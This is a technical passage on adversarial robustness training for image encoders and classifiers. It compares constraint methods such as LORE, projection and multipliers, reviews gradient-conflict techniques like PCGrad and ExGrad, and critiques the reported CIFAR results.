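If an attack finds the single worst change δ\* for an image, the gradient of the worst shift with respect to the weights can be computed by holding δ\* fixed. Changing the weights also changes δ\*, but this has no first-order effect on the shift because δ\* already maximizes it. In practice, PGD finds some other change δ̂, and the constraint uses the shift and gradient computed at δ̂.

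A weak attack can therefore make an unsafe encoder appear to satisfy the limit. Suppose an encoder has gains of 1.2 and 0.7 on its two inputs, and the limit on the worst shift is ε. The worst attack changes only the first input and shifts the representation by 1.2ε. A weaker attack that changes both inputs equally produces a shift of 0.98ε, which is within the limit, so the correction is zero. An even weaker attack, which changes only the second input, produces a shift of 0.7ε. If the limit were 0.6ε, this attack would trigger a correction, but the correction would lower the second gain and leave the first at 1.2.

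Real attacks fall short in this way. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that FGSM, a single-step attack popular for its speed, underestimated worst-case vulnerability. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* reports that attacks built with cosine similarity can fail to fool CLIP under a richer measure of similarity, and that encoders fine-tuned on such attacks are less robust. Training may also weaken the attack, because an encoder can lower the measured shift by masking its gradients.

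Given this, LORE's choice of constraint looks better. LORE limits how far clean representations move, which we can measure for a given image by running the old and new encoders. The shift under attack, which is uncertain, is in the objective instead. A weak attack there still makes training less effective, but it can't make the encoder falsely appear to meet its limit.

### Cost and guarantees compared with multipliers

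With a seven-step attack, multiplier training needs roughly eight gradient computations per update, like ordinary adversarial training. Projection needs about nine, because it computes the gradients of the goal and the constraint separately. Each repeated correction adds about eight more, for a new attack and a new gradient.

The difference is much greater when every image has its own limit, because Rosen's formula then needs one gradient per image. Storing those gradients at four bytes per number would take about 158 gigabytes for a batch of 448 images and an encoder with 88 million weights, about the size of CLIP's ViT-B/32. LORE needs only the weighted sum of the gradients, which ordinary training software computes without storing each one.

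Projection responds to a violation immediately, while a multiplier has to grow first. But the correction applies only to the current batch of images, and the next batch may have a different average shift. The optimiser can also undo a projection. Adam, a common optimiser, scales the step for each weight separately, so if the gradient is projected before Adam uses it, the final step may no longer satisfy the constraint. Momentum has a similar effect because it includes older gradients. An and colleagues therefore project the momentum, and the formula for u should likewise use the step that the optimiser proposes.

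Limits on weight norms give the strongest guarantee because they hold for every input and don't depend on an attack, but the overall bound is loose. Linearised corrections and multipliers can target a realistic limit, though neither guarantees that the finished encoder meets it on new images.

Grontas and colleagues consider Lagrangian methods little better than fixed penalties in this respect. Πnet and ENFORCE provide stronger guarantees by projecting each output when the network is in use, instead of constraining the weights during training. This works for constraints that can be checked from one input and its output. Checking a robustness limit requires the representations of both a clean image and an attacked one, but an encoder in use receives only one of these images.

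LORE's clean limit could take this form if the developer kept the original CLIP encoder and moved each new representation to within the permitted distance of the original one. But an attack on an image also displaces the original encoder's representation, so the projection would pull the robust encoder's output towards the displaced representation and restore much of the vulnerability that fine-tuning had removed.

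### When clean and robust gradients conflict

Even without a fixed limit, projection can stop the gradients for clean and attacked images from working against each other. PCGrad, a method from 2020, treats two gradients as conflicting if their inner product is negative. When they conflict, it removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, then adds the results.

Suppose the clean loss has the gradient (1, 0) and the robust loss has the gradient (−1.8, 2.4). Their sum is (−0.8, 2.4), and a small step against it would raise the clean loss. After projection the gradients are (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 2.4). Their sum, (0.64, 2.88), has a positive inner product with both original gradients, so a small enough step against it lowers both losses. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026) proves this for any two conflicting gradients that don't lie on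 the same line.

The guarantee doesn't extend to three or more losses. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) gives a case where PCGrad's combined direction still conflicts with one of the original gradients. Repeating the projections removes the conflict, but the result depends on the order of the losses, as it did with the two gain limits.

PCGrad also does almost nothing when the gradients are nearly at right angles. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) reports this in a model that both interprets and generates images. The two gradients barely opposed each other, and the main imbalance was in their lengths, which PCGrad did not correct.

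Two methods apply projection to adversarial training of classifiers. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) projects the robust gradient onto a cone around the clean gradient when the angle between them is too wide. It shows that the result is equivalent to a weighted sum of the two losses with an adjustable weight, so projection again amounts to choosing a multiplier at each step. *RAMP* (2024) compares the weight changes from clean and adversarial training layer by layer and merges the useful parts of the clean changes into the robust ones. It reports a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training alone.

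More recent uses of PCGrad are further from image encoders. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) applies it to conflicting ordinary and adversarial objectives in reinforcement learning. *Addressing Gradient Misalignment in Data-Augmented Training for Robust Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) applies it to original and augmented recordings, but the augmentations are not adversarial attacks.

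The most detailed recent experiment on image classifiers combines gradients without strictly projecting one off another. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) computes a clean gradient, a robust gradient and a third gradient from AWP, an existing method that also perturbs the network's weights in a harmful direction. For each batch, it tries a small step along each gradient, measures how the step changes the margin (the correct class's score minus the highest other score) on attacked images, and restores the weights. It then combines the gradients using three coefficients chosen to improve the predicted margins. The coefficients must add up to 1 and may be negative, but their vector's length can't exceed a limit R. The permitted coefficients therefore form a disc, which makes it easy to project a point back onto the set.

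The clean gradient's coefficient soon became negative in nearly every batch. But the combined update usually still lowered the clean loss to first order, because the robust gradients together pointed partly in the same direction as the clean gradient. That combination did not conflict with the clean gradient by PCGrad's criterion, so PCGrad would have changed nothing.

These are the results for a CIFAR-10 classifier at a budget of 8/255, averaged over three training runs:

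| Method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.0% | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| AWP | 82.6% | 56.5% | 51.1% |
| ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.8% | 56.5% | 51.3% |
| ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 81.2% | 59.0% | 50.7% |
| ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 79.8% | 59.2% | 50.0% |

As R increases, accuracy under PGD rises while accuracy under the stronger AutoAttack falls. At R = 1.2, ExGrad is 2.7 points more accurate than AWP under PGD but 1.1 points less accurate under AutoAttack. ExGrad chooses its coefficients from margins on PGD examples, so the extra freedom from a larger R mainly improves resistance to that kind of attack. A projection that relies on a measured robustness limit could fail in the same way.

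ExGrad did better on CIFAR-100. With R = 0.8, it reached 57.8% clean accuracy and 27.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 54.0% and 25.8% for AWP. But it took 1.45 times as long per epoch, and Ye and colleagues chose each method's final version by its PGD accuracy on the test set, which tends to inflate the reported figures. Their main evidence that subtracting the clean gradient is better than ignoring it comes from runs with fixed clean coefficients, where lowering the coefficient from 0 to −0.2 raised PGD accuracy from 56.4% to 57.4% but reduced clean accuracy from 83.3% to 81.2%. They give no AutoAttack results for those runs, so the gain may again be specific to PGD.
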